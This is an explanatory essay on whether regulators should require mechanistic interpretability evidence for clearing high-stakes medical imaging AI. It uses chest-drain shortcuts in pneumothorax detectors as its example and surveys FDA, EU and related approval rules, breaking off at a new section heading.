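# Should mechanistic explanations be required evidence for clearing high-stakes vision systems?

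## What is a mechanistic explanation of a vision model, and what would requiring one mean?

A vision system is software that turns images or video into a finding, a measurement or an action. Hospitals use them to look for cancers, fractures and collapsed lungs on scans, and a company needs a regulator's permission, called clearance, to sell one as a medical product. Regulators judge these products mainly by their test scores. A mechanistic explanation would be a different kind of evidence, an account of which internal parts of the model produce its output, backed by experiments that change those parts and record what happens.

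Collapsed lungs, or pneumothorax, show why such evidence might be wanted. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that learns from hospital X-rays can therefore learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found that a well-known chest X-ray model did much worse on collapsed lungs without a drain, which are the untreated and dangerous ones.

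### Training, testing and shortcuts

Most vision systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build a classifier for collapsed lungs, developers collect X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" and feed them through the network, which turns each image into a score. A training procedure compares the score with the label, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more images. Nobody writes down what a collapsed lung looks like; the procedure reinforces whatever pattern in the pixels lowers the error. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training treats two patterns as equally good if they lower the error equally well.

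Developers then test the model on labelled images kept out of training. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more collapsed lungs but causes more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, the AUC, is 1 for a model that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* gives an AUC of 0.965 for a pneumothorax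 program working alone on 125 X-rays from a single hospital.

These measures don't depend on how the model arrives at its scores, so a model can score well by using a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. Geirhos and colleagues note that no test score can show whether a network uses position or shape as long as the test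 pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

A model could score well on a test for collapsed lungs by detecting only drains. If 80 of every 100 test patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and 5 of every 100 without a collapse have one for some other reason, such a model would reach a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and an AUC of 0.875. It would miss all 20 patients whose collapse is untreated. Real models rarely rely on drains alone. The one that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined still beat chance on patients without drains, and a partial shortcut is harder to notice than a total one.

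### Four things called an explanation

Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) say in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that it is generally unclear what interpretability means in their field. Part of the problem is that researchers use "explanation" for several kinds of result that amount to quite different claims about a model.

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the pixels that most influence a model's output. The simplest kind computes, for each pixel, how much the pneumothorax score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For the drain model, the map might light up along the tube, meaning that those pixels mattered in this image by this measure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that knowing where a network looks doesn't show what it does with that part of the image. Her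 example is a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". A bright streak over a drain is ambiguous in the same way, because the tube runs across the lung and the model could be responding to either.

A concept test concerns a named thing and a whole class of images. The best-known version is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. An analyst who suspects drains collects some X-rays that show one and some random X-rays for contrast, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers for each image. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, written v, then stands for "drain". For each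 pneumothorax image x the analyst computes

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activity and h is the rest of the computation, from that layer to the pneumothorax score. S(x) is positive when a small push in the "drain" direction raises the score, and the TCAV result is the fraction of pneumothorax images for which it is positive. Any random pile of pictures also yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep only concepts whose results differ reliably from 0.5.

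For the drain model, a high result would mean that more "drain" at that layer generally raises the score for pneumothorax X-rays. It would not show the size of the effect, because the method counts only whether the effect in each image is positive or negative. A faint influence in every image therefore gives as high a result as a dominant one. The method also can't test for drains unless someone thinks of them first.

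Rudin herself prefers models that are interpretable by design. She argues that an explanation produced afterwards by a second program cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes, and restricting a model's form can guarantee it. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts each X-ray into 64 square patches, scores every patch separately with the same network, and bases the diagnosis on the average. The patches cannot exchange information, so a drain can affect the result only through the patches that contain it, and a map of the patch scores accounts for the output exactly. On ten chest findings the model reached an AUC of 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. In one false alarm for pneumothorax, the patch scores followed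 the course of a chest tube. However, an ordinary network still scores each patch, and Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that their maps show where the evidence lies but not which visual detail supplied it.

A mechanistic explanation tries to supply that missing part. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the aim as finding the components whose activity is causally responsible for a behaviour, and showing causation requires experiments. In a common one, activation patching, an investigator studying the drain model would start with two X-rays that are alike except that one shows a drain. The investigator runs the model on both, then runs it again on the X-ray with the drain while overwriting one component's activity with the values from the drain-free X-ray. If the pneumothorax score drops, that component was passing the drain's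 influence along, though the drop is much weaker evidence if the two X-rays also differ in the lung. Investigators can also set the activity to zero or to its average over many images. The finished explanation would specify an internal feature that responds to drains, the route by which it affects the pneumothorax score, and how much the score changes when the feature is silenced.

Finding a drain feature inside the model is only half of a mechanistic explanation, because a model may encode information without relying on it. Fel and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, make this distinction. Observation alone seldom shows whether the model uses the drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), small classifiers were attached to successive stages of a newer chest X-ray model. Among patients without a collapsed lung,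 the classifiers gave higher pneumothorax confidence to those with a drain. This suggests a shortcut, but a mechanistic account would still have to show by intervention that the model's own output depends on the drain information.

Fel and colleagues came closer to an intervention, using a shortcut they had planted. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every collapsed lung came with a chest drain and no other image had one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and had a language model label those features from the images. Several labels described chest drains. In the worst of the four test groups (collapse or none, drain or none), the classifier was right only 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. When the researchers retrained it with a penalty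 for relying on the suspect features, several variants matched or beat the balanced figure, so the features evidently had something to do with the failure. However, each test group had 25 patients, and the researchers had made drains and collapsed lungs coincide perfectly in the training images. The experiment also changed how a new classifier was trained, whereas a regulator would have a finished product to examine.

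The fullest philosophical account of the approach is Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They describe most work on explainable AI as "divide-and-conquer", with a separate method for each context, and hold that combining such results cannot show how a system works. They want investigators to uncover the system's functional organisation, as biologists do with organisms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later review, draws the same contrast. Kästner and Crook's method is to break a capacity into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each sub-function to a part of the network (localisation), and manipulate the parts to test the assignment. Their model case is a group of curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues traced these units through five early layers and about 50,000 weights, then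 set the weights of a replica by hand and found that it responded to images much as the original did. Few explanations of any kind have passed such a severe test, but this one covers only curve detection, an early step in sorting photographs, and reaching a diagnosis takes many more steps. Kästner and Crook allow that a useful account need not extend to the weights. For a decision on clearance, a well-tested account of the one route from drain to diagnosis might be more useful than a sketch of the whole network.

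### Who the explanation is for

A clinician and a regulator's reviewer can need different things from the same explanation. The clinician has to decide whether to act on one output for one patient, and she can see any chest drain in the image herself. The reviewer never meets the patients and has to judge from a file of test results whether the product will work in hospitals that supplied none of the data. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the model's AUC comes from features of the lungs or from the drains.

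*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) studies regulators' concerns separately from the information that medical professionals need. It uses "interpretability" to refer to a model's inner workings and "explainability" to refer to clear accounts of particular outputs. In *Beyond Explainability*, the radiology resident Khosravi compares the difference to that between seeing that a car turns left when the driver turns the wheel and knowing how the linkage makes it turn. Criteria for judging explanations divide in a similar way. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), researchers affiliated with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices, have proposed four: consistency, plausibility, fidelity to the model's mechanisms, and usefulness to clinicians. An explanation may do well on usefulness and badly on fidelity.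 For example, a map that highlights the lung might reassure a doctor even though the model is responding to a chest drain, and a reviewer would be worse off with that map than with no explanation.

Reviewers decide whether to clear a system, so the case for requiring mechanistic evidence depends on what it can do for them. Wang and colleagues list troubleshooting and auditing as a separate purpose of interpretability, and an audit has two requirements that a bedside explanation does not. The first is repeatability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) assumes that two auditors must reach the same conclusion, and argues that evidence about circuits (connected sets of features that carry out part of a computation) does not yet meet that standard. The second, which is harder to meet, is evidence that a model contains no dangerous shortcut, whereas experiments on components show that a particular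 one is present. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls verifying that something is absent "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can inspect.

### How strong a requirement

"Require mechanistic explanations" can mean at least three policies, and an argument that supports one of them may do little for another.

Under a mandatory rule, no high-stakes vision system would be cleared without a mechanistic explanation, however good its test results. The maker of a pneumothorax detector would have to identify the features that drive its output and submit the experiments that prove it. Kästner and Crook come closest to this position, suggesting that society could reasonably demand "some degree of mechanistic explainability" before it adopts technologies that may be consequential and hard to reverse. They concede that the work is slow and expensive, but see the slowness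 as partly a benefit because it would give politics time to catch up. They do not say what degree would be enough, and they decline to define "high-stakes". This policy needs the most evidence to justify it, because it would keep a well-tested product off the market whenever the methods failed to explain it.

A conditional rule would require mechanistic evidence only in certain cases, such as when there is a gap in the tests or when the manufacturer makes a particular claim. A test set might, for instance, have too few undrained patients to give a reliable score for them. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* proposes a rule triggered by a manufacturer's claim, for saliency methods. Under its proposal, a company that advertises its device as explainable should name the method in its submission and validate again if it changes the method. Supporters of a conditional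 rule would have to show that mechanistic evidence helps in the cases that trigger it, and that better tests could not fill the gap with less effort.

The weakest policy would let companies submit mechanistic evidence as optional support. Reviewers could weigh it alongside the test results but would not penalize a company for omitting it. For example, a company that had found a drain feature and trained its model not to rely on it could submit that work with its results on patients without drains. This policy would also change current practice the least. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that regulators tend to ask for transparency as an outcome and leave the method open, and that the FDA's AI documents lack what it calls "mechanistic specificity".

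## What must the maker of an imaging AI show the FDA?

The maker of an imaging AI must show the FDA how well the product performs and how the company built and tested it. No rule requires the maker to identify the internal features that produce the output. How much evidence the agency expects depends on the legal route to market and the type of software.

### Routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most imaging AI falls into Class II. The usual route to market is a notification called a 510(k), in which the company argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and the new one must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate doesn't have to use AI, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled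 Device Software Functions* (2025). A new pneumothorax detector can therefore reach the market by performing about as well as an older one. If the older one relied partly on chest drains, and both companies tested on similar X-rays, the comparison would not reveal that reliance.

A product without a predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA then creates a new device type with its own rules, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence about the product itself that gives reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" only 510(k)s; it "grants" De Novo requests and "approves" PMAs. Imaging software has moved to lower risk classes over time. In 1998 the FDA approved a PMA for the first program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms,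 and in 2020 it moved such programs to Class II.

An October 2025 petition asked the FDA to exempt much radiology AI from 510(k) review. It covered software for detection, diagnosis and triage. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the proposed conditions included an earlier clearance for a related product and a robust plan for the period after sale. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. So each new product of these types still needs its own review.

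### What the binding rules say about the algorithm

Class II devices must meet special controls, which are legal requirements the FDA writes for each device type. Federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2070 sets the controls for medical image analyzers, programs that mark possible abnormalities for a clinician. The company must supply a detailed description of the image analysis algorithms, covering "algorithm inputs and outputs, each major component or block, and algorithm limitations".

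A block is a stage of processing, such as outlining the lungs or scoring them for a collapse. In older software, engineers chose each measurement by hand, so describing the blocks came close to describing the reasoning. In a neural network, a single block can hold nearly everything the model has learned. A company could describe that block accurately, down to the number of layers, without knowing whether it responds to the edge of a collapsed lung or to a plastic tube.

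The same regulation is stricter about tests. The company must show that the software improves the performance of the clinicians who use it. Its test images must include enough cases from important groups, among them "subsets defined by clinically relevant confounders". A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the label, such as a chest drain. Read literally, the rule requires the maker of a pneumothorax detector to test it separately on patients without drains. But the rule helps only if someone at the company or the agency recognises the drain as a confounder.

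Triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, has its own regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080. The FDA created this device type in 2018 when it granted a De Novo request for Viz.ai's stroke program. The special controls again require a description of the algorithm and its blocks. However, by definition the software does not mark or highlight any location in the original image, presumably so that the radiologist still reads the whole scan. This excludes the most familiar kind of explanation, a highlighted area on the scan.

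### Standalone tests and reader studies

Companies measure performance in two main ways. In one, the standalone test, the software works alone on images for which investigators have already established the right answers, called the reference standard. For X-rays, this standard is often the judgment of several radiologists. The FDA recommends that the company report who the radiologists were, what they saw and how often they disagreed.

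The company should also set its targets before the test and account for chance. Suppose the target for sensitivity is 80%, and the software finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs. The observed sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. The software passes because the whole interval is above 80%. It would fail with a target of 87%, even though it scored 90%, because software with a true sensitivity of 86% could plausibly have produced the same result.

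In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software, and investigators compare the results. Often, each clinician reads every case twice, some weeks apart, so that memory of the first reading fades. The analysis must account for differences between clinicians as well as between patients. Reader studies are typically the main evidence for imaging software that aids a clinician's decision, while standalone results matter more as software becomes more autonomous.

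A reader study can expose some shortcuts. A program that detected only drains could reach a respectable AUC by itself, but it would add little to the work of radiologists, who can see the drains. However, the study's result is an average over all its cases, which could hide the failures of a program that relied on drains only in part. Such a program could help with obvious collapses and still leave a radiologist falsely reassured about a small, untreated one.

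Both kinds of test can also overstate the performance of software that rejects difficult images. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model. One has a stricter image-quality filter and therefore scores better, although some of the pictures it discards may be good photographs of hard cases. The agency suggests counting the discarded images and recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

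### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's fullest account of what a company should submit is its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025. The guidance is not binding, and the agency explains that "should" in such documents means recommended, not required. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when the FDA listed it among the guidance it most wants to finish in the 2027 fiscal year.

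The recommended model description is much more detailed than the one in the special controls. It covers the architecture, features, parameters, loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), training methods, any pre-trained model used as a starting point, and how the company chose its thresholds. The FDA wants enough detail "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This is a high standard, but it covers only how to build the model. A practitioner who followed the description of a drain-dependent model, using the same X-rays, would probably produce another drain-dependent model and could do so without noticing the drains.

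The FDA calls the model "part of the mechanism of action" of an AI device. In drug regulation, that phrase refers to how a medicine produces its effect in the body. For AI devices, however, the agency concludes from it that companies must explain clearly how they collected, labelled and divided their data.

Much of the document therefore concerns data. Test images should generally come from sites that supplied none of the training images, a practice called external validation, and the developers should have no access to them. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate and warns that a single site usually isn't enough. Testing at several sites is a good way to catch a shortcut that exists at only one hospital, such as a particular marker in the corner of its X-rays. It is unlikely to catch a model's reliance on chest drains, because doctors everywhere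 put them into patients with collapsed lungs.

The agency knows about shortcuts, though it usually calls them confounders or spurious correlations. It warns that models can learn features peculiar to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients. In one of its examples, every diseased case in the training images came from the same instrument. In another, the melanoma photographs include a ruler, which doctors place beside a suspicious mole to record its size. A model trained on these photographs may learn to detect rulers, which would make its predictions "seemingly accurate (but misleading)".

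The FDA acknowledges that if the validation images contain the same confounders as the development images, it may be "particularly difficult" to identify the spurious correlations behind correct predictions. It adds elsewhere that the difficulty is greater with complex models, whose important variables people may not be able to understand. Advocates of mechanistic evidence could cite both points, but the FDA responds by asking for more information about how well the data represent the patients and for better and more varied test data, without suggesting that anyone look inside the model.

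Its other main response is subgroup analysis, reporting performance separately for different kinds of patients and images. The analysis should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment such as the brand of camera, and other relevant confounding factors, which could include chest drains. But unless the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA does not expect the study to include enough patients for a statistically firm result in each one, only "reasonable numbers". If a test contained 20 patients with untreated collapsed lungs and the software found 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 27% to 73%. A reviewer would have reason to worry, but the interval would be too wide to show whether the detector was mediocre or dangerous.

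If the company did find that its model depended on drains, a warning in the instructions might not be enough, because the FDA says that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not by itself control it. The draft guidance also includes a sample model card, a short public summary of a product, with a place for known biases and failure modes. The card is optional, and companies may leave trade secrets out of their public summaries, so outside researchers usually have much less information than the agency's reviewers.

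### Does the FDA refuse AI that nobody can explain?

The FDA's draft guidance does not support the trade-press claim that the agency will not clear AI that its makers cannot explain. It discusses explainability in one paragraph of an appendix about communicating with users. There the FDA says that explanation tools and visualizations can make a model more transparent and increase confidence in its output, but that bad ones "could also significantly mislead users". It recommends that companies develop and validate these tools through appropriate testing. The recommendation applies only to companies that offer them. A company that offers a heatmap, for example, should be able to show that the heatmap works.

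Another appendix contradicts the claim more directly. The FDA contrasts simple decision trees, which a user can generally follow, with deep neural networks. It says that a complete explanation of the basis of a deep network's recommendation may not be feasible, even with comprehensive information on "inputs, nodes, and weights". It treats this as a risk for users, who may be unable to check whether a recommendation is appropriate, and suggests testing whether they can find, understand and apply the information they do receive. The agency never says that such networks are unfit for the market.

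The claim may come partly from the special controls, which a company would fail to meet if it refused to describe its algorithm. Reviewers can also request more information about a particular product, and the draft guidance doesn't prevent them from asking for experiments on a model's internal features. Companies can therefore submit mechanistic evidence if they choose, and reviewers could perhaps demand it in a doubtful case, but this is not a general requirement.

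US law does encourage explanation in one case, the exemption for clinical decision support. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on it. A program that suggests a drug might qualify if it shows the guideline and the patient data behind the suggestion. An opaque program would not, and its maker might have to go through FDA review.

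This exemption does not cover imaging AI, because the statute excludes software intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". A pneumothorax program with an excellent mechanistic explanation therefore needs the same clearance as one with none. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but guidance cannot remove an exclusion that Congress wrote into the law. One plausible reason for the exclusion is that a clinician can check a recommendation against a guideline but cannot check a score computed from millions of pixels in the same way.

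### What the cleared products supplied

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised under these rules by 5 December 2025, using the agency's database and a radiology catalogue. Most are for imaging. In a letter about the exemption petition, the Radiological Society of North America, a professional body, said radiology accounted for more than 75% of over 1,000 cleared algorithms, using the figure to describe how widely its field has adopted AI (RSNA, 2026).

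Lunde searched a register of clinical trials and the medical literature for studies of each device. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that enrols patients and follows them forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Of the studies, 62% were observational, with small and homogeneous groups of patients and little analysis of subgroups. Lunde blames financial incentives, the practical difficulty of running trials across many hospitals, and the FDA's reliance on predicates.

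The other devices may still have been tested, since standalone tests and reader studies on stored images often appear in no trial register, and a company may submit them to the FDA without publishing them. But the figures do show that the evidence behind most products depends heavily on the choice of images. They also complicate the case for requiring mechanistic explanations. Someone who finds the existing evidence too thin could reasonably ask for prospective trials first, because the methods for running them are well established.

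### IDx-DR, a device built from lesion detectors

The retinal screening system IDx-DR had a prospective trial and a design that people could partly understand. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and this condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if untreated. Many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations. The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff founded IDx to offer screening in primary care clinics. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software detects whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. No clinician has to interpret the photographs.

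The software first runs separate detectors on the photograph, some of them neural networks, to look for the kinds of damage that ophthalmologists use to recognise the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. A further stage combines their outputs into a decision. An investigator can therefore see which lesions the system found before it referred a patient, and a feature that resembles none of them, such as a mark left by the camera, has fewer ways to influence the result. The design is still only partly transparent, because each neural detector learned from examples and could in principle have picked up a shortcut for its own type of lesion.

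In the main trial, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States. All had diabetes, and none had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The company locked the software before the trial began. The clinics' own staff, who had no experience of retinal photography, operated the cameras after a short training course. An independent reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from a more extensive set of images that the software never received, including wider-angle photographs and scans of the retina's depth.

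IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. It gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants whom the reading centre could assess (96.1%), which addresses the concern that software can look accurate by rejecting hard images. The FDA granted the De Novo request in April 2018, making IDx-DR the first authorised AI system to make a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation.

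The trial provided the kind of evidence that most products in Lunde's survey lack. It tested the finished system on new patients, with the intended operators, in the intended clinics. If the system had relied on a shortcut that failed under those conditions, its scores would probably have been lower. The lesion detectors gave a medical reason to expect similar performance elsewhere, which made the result easier to believe, but they did not replace the trial. The special controls from the decision require a technical description of the algorithm and clinical performance data, but they do not require later products to use lesion detectors. In 2020, the FDA cleared a competing system, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as the predicate, so the first product's design did not become a standard for the next.

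### Generative AI and the idea of a licensing exam

The methods described so far suit software with a narrow task, such as scoring each X-ray for pneumothorax. A generative model that writes a full report on an X-ray, or answers a doctor's questions about it, can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses on its website that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and the paper leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

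The FDA doubts that its usual tests will be practical for generative devices. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as saying that evaluation has traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and that the range of both may be too large for these devices. The FDA also cites two studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation. Opacity thus appears among the reasons for a new approach, although the FDA attributes that judgment to the studies.

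The agency proposes a "competency-based approach", inspired by the way doctors qualify, rather than methods for making the models less opaque. Axios used the analogy in the headline of *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Medical students pass exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but no examiner tests them on every case they might meet or inspects their brains.

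For a device, the equivalent of the exams would be benchmarking, a large set of standard tests on the finished product. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes ten elements of such testing. Some concern safety, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task and indicating uncertainty. Others cover clinical knowledge, measurement, communication, consistency over repeated runs and performance in different groups of patients. The last concerns agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. None of the ten calls for evidence about a model's internal workings.

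Clinical confirmation would follow, with five possible methods of increasing rigour. The least demanding is to run the device on stored data from real patients. Another is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care but clinicians don't see its outputs. The others are encounters with actors trained to play patients, clinician review of real cases, and a prospective study. How much a company had to do would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be.

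Passing an exam is weaker evidence about a vision system than about a doctor. Examiners can assume that a student who correctly diagnoses a collapsed lung on twenty X-rays has looked at the lungs, because people trained in the same way tend to make similar judgments and mistakes. A model may have passed by detecting the chest drains used to treat the condition, and a benchmark can miss this just as ordinary validation can.

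The paper does propose one kind of disclosure about the models themselves. Many companies build products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another developer, and may know little about it. The FDA suggests that the developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model, which device makers could then refer to in their own submissions. According to Innolitics, the file might cover the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. Reviewers would learn more from such a file about the model's origins than about how it reaches an answer, and the finished device would still have to pass its own tests.

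The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though four months earlier it had cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software. Lenz (2026), a device specialist at a law firm, notes in the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also says that the new terms, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, essentially describe the verification and validation that device makers already do. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington similarly interprets the discussion paper as a sign that the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. It expects that formal policy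 could take months or years.

Meanwhile, some products are being cleared through existing routes. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a device that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision and received 510(k) clearance in December 2025. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Keeping an opaque model away from the most important decision is another way to deal with its opacity, but it would not help a product whose purpose is to interpret an image.

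RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* that the FDA had received more than 500 comments after the October deadline. They came from patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers (Reuter 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and their advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its errors, but wants the scheme refined. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. Innolitics, which has argued since 2024 for lighter review before sale and more monitoring afterwards, urged companies that answered only one of the FDA's questions to choose the one about this tradeoff.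 It gave both medical and commercial reasons, including that premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Requiring a mechanistic explanation would add to these premarket costs.

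## What do other regulators ask for, in medicine and in transport?

Like the FDA, medical device regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not require companies to show which internal features produce a model's output. They ask for a description of the design and information for users, in varying detail. The EU's aviation regulator goes furthest, with draft objectives that would require a developer to work out who needs an explanation of a machine-learning system, what they need to know, and how to supply it. Road-vehicle regulators rely mainly on driving tests and, under UN regulations, on audits of the design.

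### European device law

A company that sells a medical device in the EU must put a CE mark on it to declare that it meets the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). No central agency clears the product. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body first checks the company's technical file and quality system. Notified bodies are independent testing organisations designated by national governments.

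The MDR sorts diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Class IIa is the default, class IIb covers decisions that could lead to a serious deterioration in health, and class III covers those that could lead to death or irreversible harm. A pneumothorax detector would probably fall into class IIb or III, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

The technical file must describe how the company designed, developed and validated the software. It must also cover the device's principles of operation and its "mode of action, scientifically demonstrated if necessary". A strict reader could take that phrase to require a description of the features that drive a neural network's output. But the same clause applies to every device from bandages to pacemakers, and a software company can plausibly satisfy it by describing the inputs, processing steps and outputs.

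EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. The company must show that the output corresponds to a real clinical condition, that the software computes it accurately and reliably, and that it is clinically useful for the intended patients. A detector that relied on chest drains would pass the first part, because a finding of "pneumothorax" has the same medical meaning whatever pixels produced it. It could pass or fail the other two, depending on the test images, as in the United States. The MDR requires a description of the design and, through the instructions for use, information for users about performance and remaining risks, but not an account of internal mechanism.

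### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" systems on top of the device rules. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for the law that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a check by a notified body. MDCG (2025), the group of national authorities that writes EU device guidance, lists classes IIa, IIb and III as meeting that condition. These classes cover practically all software that reads scans for a diagnosis. The high-risk label does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

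Annex IV of the Act requires a company's technical documentation to explain in general terms how the system and its algorithms work, why the developers designed it that way, what they assumed, what it optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase is the closest that EU law on medical AI comes to requiring a mechanistic explanation. If "parameters" means the weights of a neural network, there are millions of them, too many to describe one by one, and a company would need something like a mechanistic explanation to say anything useful about them as a group. If it means the main settings and input variables, a few paragraphs would be enough. The second reading seems more likely, because Annex IV also covers systems that are not neural networks and the surrounding items all concern design. The technical standards that should eventually settle the question are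 late.

Under Article 13, the company that develops a system (the provider) must make its operation transparent enough for the organisations that use it (deployers, such as hospitals) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its performance for specific groups of people and any technical capability it has to help explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", Article 13 does not plainly oblige the provider of a pneumothorax detector that offers no explanation of its scores to build that capability.

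Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice signs of malfunction, resist the tendency to trust it too readily, and override or stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". A radiologist could meet these requirements by knowing that the detector performs worse on small collapses and by checking each flagged image herself. She would not need to know that the model had learned to detect drains, although knowing this would make her a much better overseer.

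The 2024 Act also lets notified bodies make a reasoned request for access to a trained model and its parameters, but only after they have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking compliance. An expert with that access could search for a drain feature and measure the effect of silencing it. The company must provide access but does not have to explain what the parameters do. The Act thus requires a fuller description of the design and more information for users than the MDR does, but lets reviewers decide whether to investigate the mechanism.

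### Does the right to an explanation reach patients?

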